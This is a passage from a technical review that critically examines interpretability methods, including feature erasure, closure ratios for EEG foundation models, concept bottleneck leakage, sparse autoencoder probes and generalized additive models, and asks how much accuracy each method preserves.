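where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For two single features, CKA is simply their squared correlation. For larger sets, it can be low even when one set contains the other. If an embedding has 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and one of them equals the mean power of a recording, CKA between the embedding and mean power is only 0.1. A linear probe would recover mean power perfectly.

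Yanchenko, Soltani and colleagues (2021), in *A Methodology for Exploring Deep Convolutional Features in Relation to Hand-Crafted Features*, used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar hand-engineered features, such as mean power and wavelet summaries, were to the layers of small networks that classified instruments, composers and orchestras from sound. The early and middle layers were the most similar. In the last convolutional layer, untrained networks were more similar to the hand-engineered features than trained ones were, so high similarity is poor evidence that a network learned the features through training.

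The study also tested whether hand-engineered features add less when they are similar to the network's features. In a task with ten orchestras, the network's features gave an accuracy of 82.32%. Adding mean power, which was very similar to them, gave 82.35%, while adding a less similar set of four hand-engineered features gave 84.23%. Mean power is a weak test, though, because it scored only 12.9% by itself and had little to add regardless of similarity. The mean wavelet feature is a better test because it scored 74.1% by itself and was also very similar to the network's features. Adding it didn't improve accuracy.

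### Erasing a feature

To find out which encoded features the networks rely on, the audit removes each one from the layer where the probe read it best.

1. The method computes the covariance between the feature and each of the layer's 200 numbers. Together these covariances define a direction. (Most features have six columns, such as their mean and maximum across electrodes, so there can be up to six directions.)
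2. It subtracts the part of each recording's values that lies along that direction. Suppose a layer has two numbers, whose covariances with the feature are 3 and 4, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). If a recording's values are 10 and 5 above average, the part along the direction is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. Subtracting 10 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (4, −3).
3. The rest of the network runs unchanged on the edited values, and the researchers measure how far its score falls.

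After this edit, the feature has no covariance with any of the layer's numbers, so no linear model can use them to predict it better than a constant. The method is a simplified form of an eraser from *LEACE* (2023), which achieves the same result with the smallest possible average change to the representation. The simplified version generally changes the representation more than necessary, so some of the drops may be too large.

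A network counted as using a feature if it encoded the feature and removing the feature lowered performance by more than removing random directions did. The drop also had to be statistically significant after correction for testing 63 features. 648 combinations of feature, network and task (68.6%) met these criteria. In another 199 (21.1%), the network encoded the feature, but the test didn't show that the network used it. All three networks used 50 of the 63 features on at least two tasks.

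The networks may rely on fewer than 50 separate features, because erasing one feature also removes part of any feature correlated with it. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, A and B, with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, and the classifier reads only A. Erasing B also removes most of A, and what remains has a correlation of 0.44 with the original A. The score falls, so B counts as used, although the classifier never reads it. The full LEACE method would have the same problem. Many EEG features are strongly correlated, including several of the band energies and their ratios.

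The controls are also fairly weak. A random direction among 200 usually carries little information, so removing it does little harm. The researchers ran two further controls, which built erasers from shuffled features and from random numbers, but a feature did not have to pass either to count as used. They also calculated uncertainty as if segments from the same person were independent, which probably makes the intervals too narrow.

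Some edits appear to have broken the network. On TUSL, erasing any one of six features lowered LaBraM's macro-F1 from 0.700 to 0.171, which is about what a three-class classifier would score if it gave every recording the same label.

Erasure can also miss features that a network uses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that nonlinear models may still recover a feature after linear erasure, and the later layers of these networks are nonlinear. Some of the 199 combinations may therefore involve features that the network does use. The 68.6% could be too high or too low and is best read as the share of combinations in which damaging the feature's direction also damaged the predictions.

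Avramidis and colleagues tested whether networks use the information they encode. They gave each network the wrong electrode positions while leaving the brain signals unchanged, in a task with four kinds of imagined movement. LaBraM's embedding changed greatly, but its balanced accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, from 35.4% to 34.3% (figures rounded). LaBraM encoded the positions, but its classifier seems to have gained almost nothing from them. With the same change, REVE's accuracy fell by 11.5 points and CSBrain's by 10.4, leaving both at about 34%.

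### Do the features recover 79% of the advantage?

The third part of the audit trains a logistic regression on the features that each network used. It then calculates a closure ratio:

(score of the features − score of random numbers) / (score of the network − score of random numbers).

The random numbers are noise with as many columns as the features. For CSBrain on TUSL, the features scored 0.618, the noise 0.268 and the network 0.932, so the ratio is

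(0.618 − 0.268) / (0.932 − 0.268) = 0.527.

The paper reports that the features recover an average of 79.3% of the networks' advantage over the random baseline across the 15 pairs of network and task.

A classifier trained on noise performs at about chance, so all performance above chance counts toward the features in this ratio. Any reasonable set of features would do well by this measure. The researchers also tested a minimal baseline of only the energies in five frequency bands, and the same ratio can be calculated for it. The table shows averages across the three networks. Scores are macro-F1 for sleep and TUSL, and AUROC for the rest.

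| Task | Band energies | Selected features | Networks | Closure, selected features | Closure, band energies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.990 | 99% | 98% |
| Sleep stage | 0.661 | 0.748 | 0.783 | 94% | 80% |
| Seizure | 0.881 | 0.840 | 0.921 | 81% | 91% |
| TUSL | 0.693 | 0.615 | 0.799 | 66% | 83% |
| Arithmetic or rest | 0.686 | 0.687 | 0.826 | 56% | 57% |
| Average | | | | 79% | 82% |

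The five band energies recover 82%, slightly more than the features the audit selected. The band energies scored higher in seven of the 15 pairs, including all six for seizures and TUSL. The headline figure is therefore almost no evidence of whether the audit found the right features.

Band energies would be a more informative baseline than noise. On sleep, the selected features closed between 61% and 79% of the gap between band energies and each network, which is good evidence that features other than band energies help there. On seizures and TUSL, the selected features closed none of the gap.

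The paper suggests that the remaining gaps may come from signal structure that the 63 features don't capture, or from combinations of them that a linear model can't use. On TUSL, part of the gap has a simpler explanation. All 63 features together scored 0.630, but the band energies, which are among the 63, scored 0.693 alone. The lower score must therefore be estimation error from fitting up to 328 columns to only 109 training recordings. A classifier with fewer columns or a stronger penalty would probably have closed some of the gap.

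The networks still outperformed band energies on every task, though only very slightly on depression. Jeon and colleagues found a similar lead on a two-class version of TUSL, where band power had an AUROC between 0.645 and 0.690 and the best fine-tuned network had 0.758. However, none of their frozen networks beat band power on emotion or imagined movement.

The closure ratio compares only the overall scores of the features and the network, so even a ratio of 100% wouldn't show that they use the same information. Two binary classifiers that are each right on 80% of cases can agree on as few as 60% if they make their mistakes on different cases.

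### Better features or better learning?

*Explaining Translationese* (Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues, 2022) swapped features between classifiers to test whether a network's advantage comes from its features or its classifier. The task was to distinguish original German paragraphs from ones translated from Spanish, using about 42,000 paragraphs. The 108 hand-engineered features included counts of different kinds of word and measures of how predictable the text was.

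| Features | Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered | Linear support vector machine | 73.2% |
| Hand-engineered | BERT network trained on the features | 72.8% |
| Learned by fine-tuned BERT | Linear support vector machine | 92.0% |
| Learned by fine-tuned BERT | BERT's own classifier | 92.2% |

Changing the features made a difference of about 19 points, while changing the classifier made almost none. The upper half of the table is more informative, because even a large network did no better with the hand-engineered features than a linear model did. The lower half is less surprising. Fine-tuning had already arranged BERT's representation so that a linear classifier could separate originals from translations, so part of the improvement attributed to the features comes from better learning.

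The researchers also trained a BERT network to predict the 108 features before fine-tuning it on the translation task. It reached 89.3%, the same as a BERT network without this step. They conclude that the hand-engineered features are probably a subset of what BERT learns, but they also mention that fine-tuning could have erased the features, which would give the same result. Adding the features to a fine-tuned BERT and measuring the gain would have been a more direct test.

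Some of what BERT learned had little to do with translation. The words that contributed most to its predictions included "nicaragua", "bilbao" and "stuttgart", which suggests that it relied partly on topic. A network can therefore learn information that the hand-engineered features lack and still be no better at the intended task.

### Shared, unique and joint information

Partial information decomposition splits what two sources reveal about a target into four parts. For hand-engineered features g, an embedding z and a target y, these are the shared information R, which either source provides; the unique information U_g and U_z, which only one of them provides; and the joint information S, which appears only when both are available. (Papers usually call R redundant and S synergistic.) They satisfy three equations:

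I(g; y) = R + U_g

I(z; y) = R + U_z

I(g, z; y) = R + U_g + U_z + S

*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives an example in which the target is three random bits. Suppose z contains the first bit, the second bit, and a copy of the third that a coin toss has either flipped or left unchanged. Suppose g contains the second bit and the result of the coin toss. The first bit is unique to z, and the second is shared. The third is joint information, because recovering it requires both the copy in z and the coin toss result in g.

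Subtracting the second equation from the third shows that adding g to z provides U_g + S. A fusion experiment estimates this sum, so it can't show whether the new features are informative by themselves or only in combination with the embedding.

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so researchers also have to define one of the parts. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula for jointly Gaussian data, in which R is the smaller of I(g; y) and I(z; y). This is easy to compute but can count unrelated information as shared. If the target is two independent bits and each source contains a different one, the formula gives 1 bit of shared information and no unique information.

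*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes another definition, based on all joint distributions that preserve each source's relationship with the target. It gives the more natural answer of 1 unique bit for each source. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) cites several other definitions, so an estimate of shared information means little unless the definition is stated. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that the full calculation becomes intractable with six or more sources, so researchers can compare 63 features as one block with an embedding but can't treat each feature as a separate source.

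Ramesh and colleagues applied their formula to parts of the same images rather than to features and embeddings. They divided small photographs into components, ordered by how much they vary between images. Pairs of components had a lot of shared and joint information about the object in the picture but little unique information. The low unique information is partly due to the formula, which always sets the weaker source's unique information to zero.

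Their training experiments are more convincing. They filtered ImageNet photographs until only fine detail remained and people could no longer recognise the objects. A network trained on these images still reached 65% accuracy. But when a network trained on ordinary photographs received images without the coarse detail, its accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance. The fine detail contained plenty of information about the object, but the ordinary network had apparently learned to rely on the coarse detail. The filtered images also looked unlike anything in its training data, which may account for some of the fall.

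### Why overlapping features can still add something

A high R² from a probe means that an embedding contains most of a feature's variance, but the missing part may still matter for predicting the target. Suppose a feature is g = z + e, where z is the embedding, e is independent of it, and both are Gaussian. If z accounts for 90% of the feature's variance, a probe that predicts g from z has an R² of 0.9. If the target is whether e is positive, predictions from the embedding alone are right 50% of the time and predictions from the feature alone about 60%. Predictions that use both are always right, because subtracting z from g gives e.

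*SignalMC-MED* (2026) found that adding hand-engineered ECG features to embeddings consistently improved predictions, even when the embeddings alone were more accurate than the features alone. Hand-engineered features can also help by supplying a single kind of information, such as the payment timing that the bank embeddings captured poorly.

Embeddings can also hold information that common hand-engineered features lack. Avramidis and colleagues scrambled the phases of EEG recordings while roughly preserving their power at each frequency. Linear classifiers using embeddings from REVE and LaBraM could clearly distinguish the real recordings from the scrambled ones. Classifiers using embeddings from CBraMod and CSBrain did no better than those using the power spectrum alone.

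In a second test, the researchers added either seizure-like waves or noise of the same power to recordings without seizures. REVE's predicted probability of a seizure rose by 0.158 more with the waves than with the noise. For a classifier based on the power spectrum, the difference was 0.027, and no other network clearly beat that classifier. The audit of 63 features didn't include REVE, so it may have missed the network that would add the most information to those features.

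## Can a learned representation be turned into interpretable features without losing accuracy?

Several methods keep a network's learned representation but base its predictions on quantities that people can name. They are worth using only if they preserve most of the network's accuracy and the quantities measure what their names suggest.

### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits a network into two stages. The first converts an image into scores for named concepts, such as "bone spurs" or "black wings". The second predicts the answer only from those scores. People choose the concepts and label them in the training images, but the network learns to recognise them, so nobody has to write a formula for each concept.

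The researchers trained the stages in three ways. In the independent version, the second stage learns from the true concept labels. In the sequential version, it learns from the first stage's predictions. The joint version trains both stages at once to minimise

error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts,

where a small λ lets the network alter the concept scores if that improves the answer.

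One task was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts. The other was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists consider when grading. The knee column gives the root mean square error, so lower is better.

| Model | Birds, accuracy | Knees, error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 75.7% | 0.418 |
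| Joint bottleneck | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network, also trained to predict the concepts | 83.8% | 0.425 |

The bottleneck models were 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on birds and no less accurate on knees. But they learned from concept labels, which the ordinary network didn't have. The network in the last row used the same labels as an extra training target but didn't have to base its final predictions on the concepts. The best bottleneck model is 3.7 points behind that network on birds and roughly tied with it on knees. The tie isn't surprising, since radiologists use these concepts to grade knees.

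A bottleneck also lets a person correct the model. If a radiologist sees that the model has scored an artifact as a bone spur, she can change the score and the second stage will update the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, so the size of the benefit in a clinic is unknown.

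In one joint model with a small λ, replacing the scores with the true concepts slightly increased the error. The second stage had apparently learned to use scores that no longer quite matched the concepts they were named after.

### Leakage

This problem is called leakage, and it occurs when the concept scores carry information about the answer that the concepts don't contain. Suppose crows and ravens both have black wings, and the first stage gives "black wings" a score of 0.95 for crows and 0.85 for ravens. Both scores round to yes, but a second stage that receives the decimals can use the difference to tell the two species apart. A person reading the scores would wrongly think it had used wing color.

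Rounding doesn't always prevent this. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote. A network that recognises the species from the bird's head can therefore correctly predict "black wings" for a photograph where the wings are hidden.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined how much of the accuracy on this bird dataset comes from the concepts. The species-wide labels agreed with the original annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. When the researchers trained classifiers directly on the individual annotations, the best one identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, compared with the over 70% reported for widely used concept models.

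A network can legitimately exceed the 37.5%. A single online worker annotated each photograph, and a network can learn to average out such workers' mistakes and measure shades of colour that a yes-or-no label leaves out. Saralajew and colleagues therefore also restricted the network so that each concept score depended on one small patch of the photograph. A probe's accuracy at identifying species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the annotations support. Some of that drop may be due to losing legitimate information, because a small patch can't show a bird's overall size. Still, the result suggests that much of the usual accuracy comes from features of the whole bird rather than from the named parts.

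Even among the restricted scores, many for body, wing and tail concepts responded mainly to the bird's head. Another design, the concept embedding model, gives each concept a vector as well as a score. Covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed those scores, and the scores alone couldn't reproduce the model's predictions.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues, according to the audit's summary, that a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need leakage to be accurate and to respond properly to corrections. This is a reasonable case for keeping some leakage, but the explanation is still incomplete. For example, if the list omits the features that separate crows from ravens, the concept scores won't show a reader how the model told them apart.

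Newer models differ in how much they leak. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces each model's concept scores with the true values, which should help if the second stage really uses the concepts. Accuracy rose for three kinds of bottleneck, including the paper's own, but fell sharply for "label-free" bottlenecks, which don't need human concept labels.

In 2026, as in 2020, some concept models had reported accuracy not far below that of ordinary networks. It is much less certain, at least for identifying birds, that they reach this accuracy by using the concepts.

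### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Concept bottlenecks need a list of concepts in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds features that a person or a language model names afterwards. Researchers mostly apply sparse autoencoders to a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each piece of text.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard equations. For activations x, the autoencoder computes features f and then tries to rebuild x from them:

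f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The function σ sets most of the features to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f), where the penalty S grows as more features become active. The full set of features, called the dictionary, is usually several times larger than the number of activations, but only a few dozen features might be active at once. To name a feature, someone reads the texts that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common.

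The feature names depend on the size of the dictionary. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because one active feature per object is sparser than two. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks, where a feature for "Einstein" could be split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Either description may be correct, so there is no single correct list of features.

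### Sparse features against ordinary probes

Sparse features can't add information to the activations, and they usually lose some because the reconstruction x̂ isn't a perfect copy of the activations x. They could still reduce estimation error if one of them already measures the property of interest.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page, using activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. Their sparse probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose averages differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and boosted trees.

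To imitate a practitioner's choice, the researchers picked the method with the best validation AUROC for each task and measured its AUROC on test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, adding sparse probes to the options changed the choice on 14 tasks and slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

Harder conditions, where sparse features should have helped, made little difference:

- **Few labels.** The researchers varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024. Sparse probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any size.
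- **Unbalanced classes.** The result was the same when they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- **Wrong labels.** They flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation scores were now unreliable too, so they compared logistic regression directly with a 128-feature sparse probe, and the sparse probe was worse on average.
- **Changed inputs.** On eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, sparse probes often did worse. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French.

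Some earlier results favoured sparse features partly because the baselines were weak. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined sparse features from every word of a text, rather than only the last, the sparse probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also used every word. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions that weak baselines don't explain every disagreement, since the studies also used different features and classifiers.

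Sparse features had one success in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a single feature flagged many sentences wrongly labelled as grammatical. On the mislabelled sentences, this feature was more accurate than logistic regression on the raw activations. The two were about equally accurate overall, so the feature must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled sentences.

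In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measure more directly how much accuracy is lost by using only a few sparse features. They classified the sentiment, topic or emotion of texts in four datasets, using eight language models and up to 2,000 training examples per class. Averaging their results over the datasets and models gives the following accuracies.

| Input to logistic regression | Mean accuracy |
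|---|---|
| All activations | 84.3% |
| 100 sparse features | 81.9% |
| 20 sparse features | 78.2% |
| 1 sparse feature | 58.6% |
| 20 random sparse features | 47.0% |

Using 20 features lowered accuracy by about six points (five to seven, depending on the language model), and using 100 lowered it by about two. A person can read 20 descriptions in a few minutes, so losing six points may be acceptable for some purposes. The dictionaries were fairly small and learned from only five million words and word pieces of Wikipedia text, so better ones might reduce the loss.

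### Are the descriptions accurate?

Delisle and Tan also tested the descriptions by having one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict whether the feature would be active on a new text. For randomly chosen features, the AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.83. It fell to between 0.64 and 0.71 when the texts that did not activate the feature activated a similar one instead. The descriptions therefore tend to identify the general subject but not exactly what activates the feature.

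The features that mattered most to the network sometimes had the worst descriptions. In GPT-2, an older language model, descriptions of the 100 features whose removal did the most damage had an AUROC of 0.47 with one describer and 0.67 with the other. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, on average 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

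Delisle and Tan traced this to one direction in the activations that varies far more than the others. The autoencoder can rebuild it from many different combinations of features. Handling that direction separately made the top features much more repeatable in the affected models, and in GPT-2 the descriptions of those features became more accurate. But classification accuracy with 20 features changed by less than one point in every language model, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

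A feature's description can also be plainly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A correct description sometimes exposes a flaw in the data. One feature that responded mainly to punctuation could separate human writing from AI writing, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. The researchers could also find this flaw by checking which words most activated an ordinary probe.

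### Using a black box to simplify tabular data

A linear model may make poor use of the named columns in tabular data. For example, a loan's risk might rise steeply between 10 and 15 months and then level off, but a linear model has to give every extra month the same effect. In *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) use a black-box model to find better inputs for the linear model.

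1. Train a flexible model, called the surrogate, on the original columns.
2. For each numerical column, set every row to the same value, average the surrogate's predictions, and repeat for other values. This gives a curve of the average prediction against the column.
3. Cut the column into intervals where the curve changes level. For a column of categories, merge the categories that lead to similar predictions.
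4. Train a logistic regression on the intervals and merged categories.

On a dataset of German loans, the method split loan duration at 12 and 30 months, producing features whose meaning a reader can check. Compared with the shortest loans, the middle group added 0.58 to the log-odds and the longest added 1.11.

Gosiewska and Biecek tested the method on 30 datasets and found no significant overall decrease in AUROC compared with the surrogate. But their test wasn't paired by dataset, so it could easily miss a small, consistent loss. Their published averages show such a loss. With tuned boosted trees as the surrogate, the simplified model was worse on 22 datasets and tied on the other eight. The median loss was 0.01, but the mean was 0.04 because a few losses were very large. On a dataset of outdoor scenes, AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.77.

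The new features are useful only if they also improve on the original columns. By the same averages, they beat plain logistic regression on nine datasets, tied on six and lost on 15. They raised scores a great deal in some cases, such as predicting electricity prices (0.75 to 0.86), and lowered them severely in others, such as the outdoor scenes, where plain logistic regression scored 0.96. The follow-up paper, *Simpler is better* (2021), says that complex models can "very often" be simplified without compromising performance. The 2020 results support that only if a loss of about 0.01 doesn't matter.

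The boosted-tree surrogates were already fairly transparent. Each tree made a single split, so the trees added up to one step-shaped curve per column, which is a generalized additive model. The experiment with these surrogates therefore mostly compares detailed curves with simpler ones. It provides little evidence about whether the method can replace a model that relies on combinations of columns. The features can't represent such combinations because the method treats each column separately.

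### Describing a sleep embedding in clinical terms

Al-Hussaini and Mitchell (2022), in *Performance and utility trade-off in interpretable sleep staging*, developed a method called NormIntSleep for data without meaningful columns. They trained a network to stage sleep from raw signals and took its embedding of 512 numbers. From the same signals, they computed clinical features such as slow-wave activity, then used ridge regression to predict each feature from the embedding. They gave a simple classifier these predictions instead of the measured features.

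The main results are averages of accuracy, macro-F1 and Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) over two datasets.

| Input | Best average score |
|---|---|
| Long feature list, measured | 0.754 |
| Long feature list, predicted from the embedding | 0.799 |
| Short clinical list, measured | 0.769 |
| Short clinical list, predicted from the embedding | 0.793 |
| The network itself | 0.821 |

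The paper's headline gain of 4.5% is the difference of 0.045 in combined score between the first two rows, and it depends on a weak baseline. That baseline, the long list, follows the features of Van Der Donckt and colleagues, but Al-Hussaini and Mitchell kept only the tenth of them that individually best separated the stages. This can leave many near-copies of the same feature, and the long list did worse than the short one. The gain over the short list is 0.030.

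The gain in accuracy comes from the network rather than from the clinical features, which only provide names for the predictions. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, and logistic regression takes a weighted sum of those predictions, so the two steps together are a linear classifier on the embedding, with some restrictions.

Those names may be misleading. The network learned to recognise sleep stages, so its embedding may contain little information beyond the stage. Suppose slow-wave activity averages 80 units in deep sleep and 20 in other stages, and the embedding records only the stage. The regression would then predict 80 for every deep-sleep epoch, including one where the measured value is 40. A clinician would read a slow-wave activity of 80 as evidence for deep sleep, when it was derived only from the network's stage classification. This is the same problem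 as leakage in concept bottlenecks.

Al-Hussaini and Mitchell show that the most influential inputs fit clinical knowledge, with slow waves mattering most for deep sleep, but the invented embedding above would also pass that check. They don't report how closely the predictions match the measured features.

### Accuracy and faithful names

| Method | Accuracy compared with the black box | Link between name and feature |
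|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 2.4 to 6.8 points lower on birds, no loss on knees | Training on human labels, which leakage can weaken |
| 20 sparse features | About 6 points lower | A description written afterwards, often only roughly right |
| Surrogate-assisted features | AUROC lower by 0.01 (median), 0.26 at worst | Exact, because the feature is a range of a named column |
| NormIntSleep | 0.022 lower on the combined score | A regression of unreported quality |

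The losses are on different tasks and scales, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The last column is easier to compare. Only the surrogate method guarantees that its feature names are accurate, because it starts from columns that people had already named. For the same reason, it can't be used on a photograph or a raw brain signal. In the other methods, the network determines what each quantity measures, just as a language model determines what counts as "confrontational tone" when it scores a text.

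A feature's name needs to be checked against the measured quantity within each class, because over a whole dataset, a score that merely encodes the class will correlate with everything related to the class. In the sleep example, the invented slow-wave score would follow the real one fairly well across the night but not at all within deep sleep. Similarly, among photographs of one bird species, the score for a wing marking should be higher in those where the marking is visible. Neither the original bottleneck study nor the sleep study reports a comparison within classes, although both had the measurements or annotations to make one.

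## Do interpretable models lose accuracy on tabular data?

On most tabular datasets, the best interpretable models are slightly less accurate than the best black-box models. The gap to boosted trees is usually small, but it is larger for the pretrained networks that lead tabular benchmarks in 2026.

Tabular data are useful for testing whether interpretable models lose accuracy because an interpretable model and a less interpretable one can start from the same readable columns, so a difference in accuracy comes from how each model uses them. With images, replacing a neural network with a short decision tree also requires replacing the pixels with features the tree can use, which changes the representation as well as the model.

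### How the main interpretable models predict

A generalized additive model (GAM) adds a constant and one curve per variable:

b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃).

Suppose a bank uses three variables to predict whether an applicant will default on a loan. It reads each contribution off that variable's curve.

| Variable | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −2.0 |
| Income | €30,000 | +0.4 |
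| Debt as a share of income | 45% | +0.9 |
| Years in current job | 8 | −0.5 |
| Total | | −1.2 |

The total is the log-odds of default, so the probability of default is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or 23%. If the applicant's debt were 20% of income and the curve at that point were −0.3, the total would be −2.4 and the probability 8%. This reduction in the debt share lowers the log-odds by 1.2 whatever the applicant's income or job.

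This makes the model readable but also limits it. If debt is dangerous only for people with low incomes, three separate curves can't show that. Many newer GAMs therefore add terms for pairs of variables, which a reader can view as heat maps. If low income and high debt together add 0.3, the first applicant's risk rises from 23% to 29%.

The curves in a classical GAM are smooth. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves from small decision trees:

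1. Training starts from a constant prediction.
2. The algorithm fits a shallow tree to the remaining errors using only the first column, and adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the prediction.
3. It does the same for every other column in turn, then returns to the first. According to *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models* (2024), it builds thousands of trees per column.
4. Adding up all the trees for one column gives that column's curve, which has steps instead of a smooth line.
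5. The algorithm can then add heat maps for the pairs of columns that best explain the remaining errors.

Ordinary boosted trees differ mainly in that one tree can split on several columns, so the final sum no longer separates into curves.

A sparse decision tree consists of a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether debt exceeds 40% of income, and one prediction for each path through them. Most programs build trees greedily, choosing the best first question and then the best next question in each branch, without revising earlier choices. This can fail when two questions are useful only together. If risk is high when exactly one of two conditions holds, neither condition predicts anything by itself, so a greedy program has no basis for choosing either.

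Generalized optimal sparse decision trees (GOSDT) avoid this by searching for the tree with the lowest value of

share of training errors + λ × number of leaves.

With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the training examples. The program can't check every tree, so it discards a partial tree as soon as it can prove that no completion would beat the best tree found so far. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that the resulting trees are smaller than greedy ones and still competitive in accuracy.

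### Comparisons on many datasets

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven generalized additive models (GAMs) with seven common models on 20 datasets, half of them classification and half regression. Two of the common models, linear (or logistic) regression and decision trees, were also interpretable. The other five were random forests, two kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost and CatBoost) and two neural networks. Tuning the models took 68,500 runs, or about 245 per model on each dataset.

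They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This means that black boxes don't always win, but it leaves room for a small average lead. (One explanation for small gaps is that many tables allow a large Rashomon set, in which some of the nearly best models are simple.)

A much larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion, although the neural networks tested were weak. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that had tested both kinds of model on a total of 430 datasets. Neither was consistently better. The original researchers judged the network better on 27% of datasets and the GAM better on 19%, and most of the rest had no clear verdict. Networks tended to do better on tables with more rows and more columns.

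The typical dataset in the review was small, with a median of 1,400 rows and seven predictors. Where papers gave enough detail to count the networks' parameters, the median was 21, excluding the input layer. Seventy percent of the networks whose depth was reported had a single hidden layer. The review therefore shows that GAMs can match the networks that applied researchers typically used, which were far simpler than today's best tabular networks.

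In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested their own GAM against stronger competitors. The GAM had smooth curves and a term for every pair of columns, and they ran it without tuning on the 300 datasets of the TALENT benchmark. It ranked 11th of 29 models in regression and 7th of 32 in classification. The leading models included boosted trees and modern neural networks, but their typical advantage over a plain neural network was similar to the GAM's.

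This GAM is harder to interpret when there are more columns, because the number of pairs to look at grows from three with three columns to 190 with 20. The researchers also found that a version without pairs, which has only one curve per column, was less accurate on the datasets they tried.

Billa and colleagues tested a larger set of interpretable methods on 137 regression and 79 classification datasets. They used nine methods for regression and seven for classification, with four methods in both groups. In regression, the most accurate methods were EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. In classification, no method was reliably better than the others. Methods that search for especially simple models took much longer to train.

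This study compares interpretable methods only with each other, not with random forests, boosted trees or large neural networks, so it can't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model. It shows that the choice of interpretable model matters in regression, so a study that compares a black box only with linear regression will probably overstate the loss.

### Evidence of a cost in particular fields

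In *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024) predicted daily bicycle traffic in four cities from variables such as the weather and public holidays. They ranked models from most to least interpretable, first by type and then by number of parameters. Among the interpretable models, those harder to interpret tended to predict better (rank correlation 0.36), but among the black boxes there was almost no correlation (−0.05).

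The first correlation is evidence that very simple models can underfit. Obster and colleagues deliberately included a version of each model type with few parameters, which partly explains the pattern, but the correlation was about the same (0.38) when they counted only tuned models. R² rose by only about 0.004 for each step down the ranking. The correlation doesn't measure the gap between the best interpretable model and the best black box. The researchers also warn against generalizing from bicycle traffic to other data.

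*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) measures that gap more directly, by predicting whether someone would accept a donated kidney within its first 100 offers. In the United States, hospitals receive kidney offers in the order of a waiting list, and nearly 30% of recovered kidneys are never transplanted. Organizations sometimes offer a kidney out of sequence to keep it from going unused, which is unfair to the patients they skip.

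| Predictor | Accuracy on 21,574 kidneys |
|---|---|
| Always "accepted" | 0.655 |
| Standard clinical score, calibrated | 0.739 |
| Single decision tree | 0.788 |
| Random forest | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.815 |

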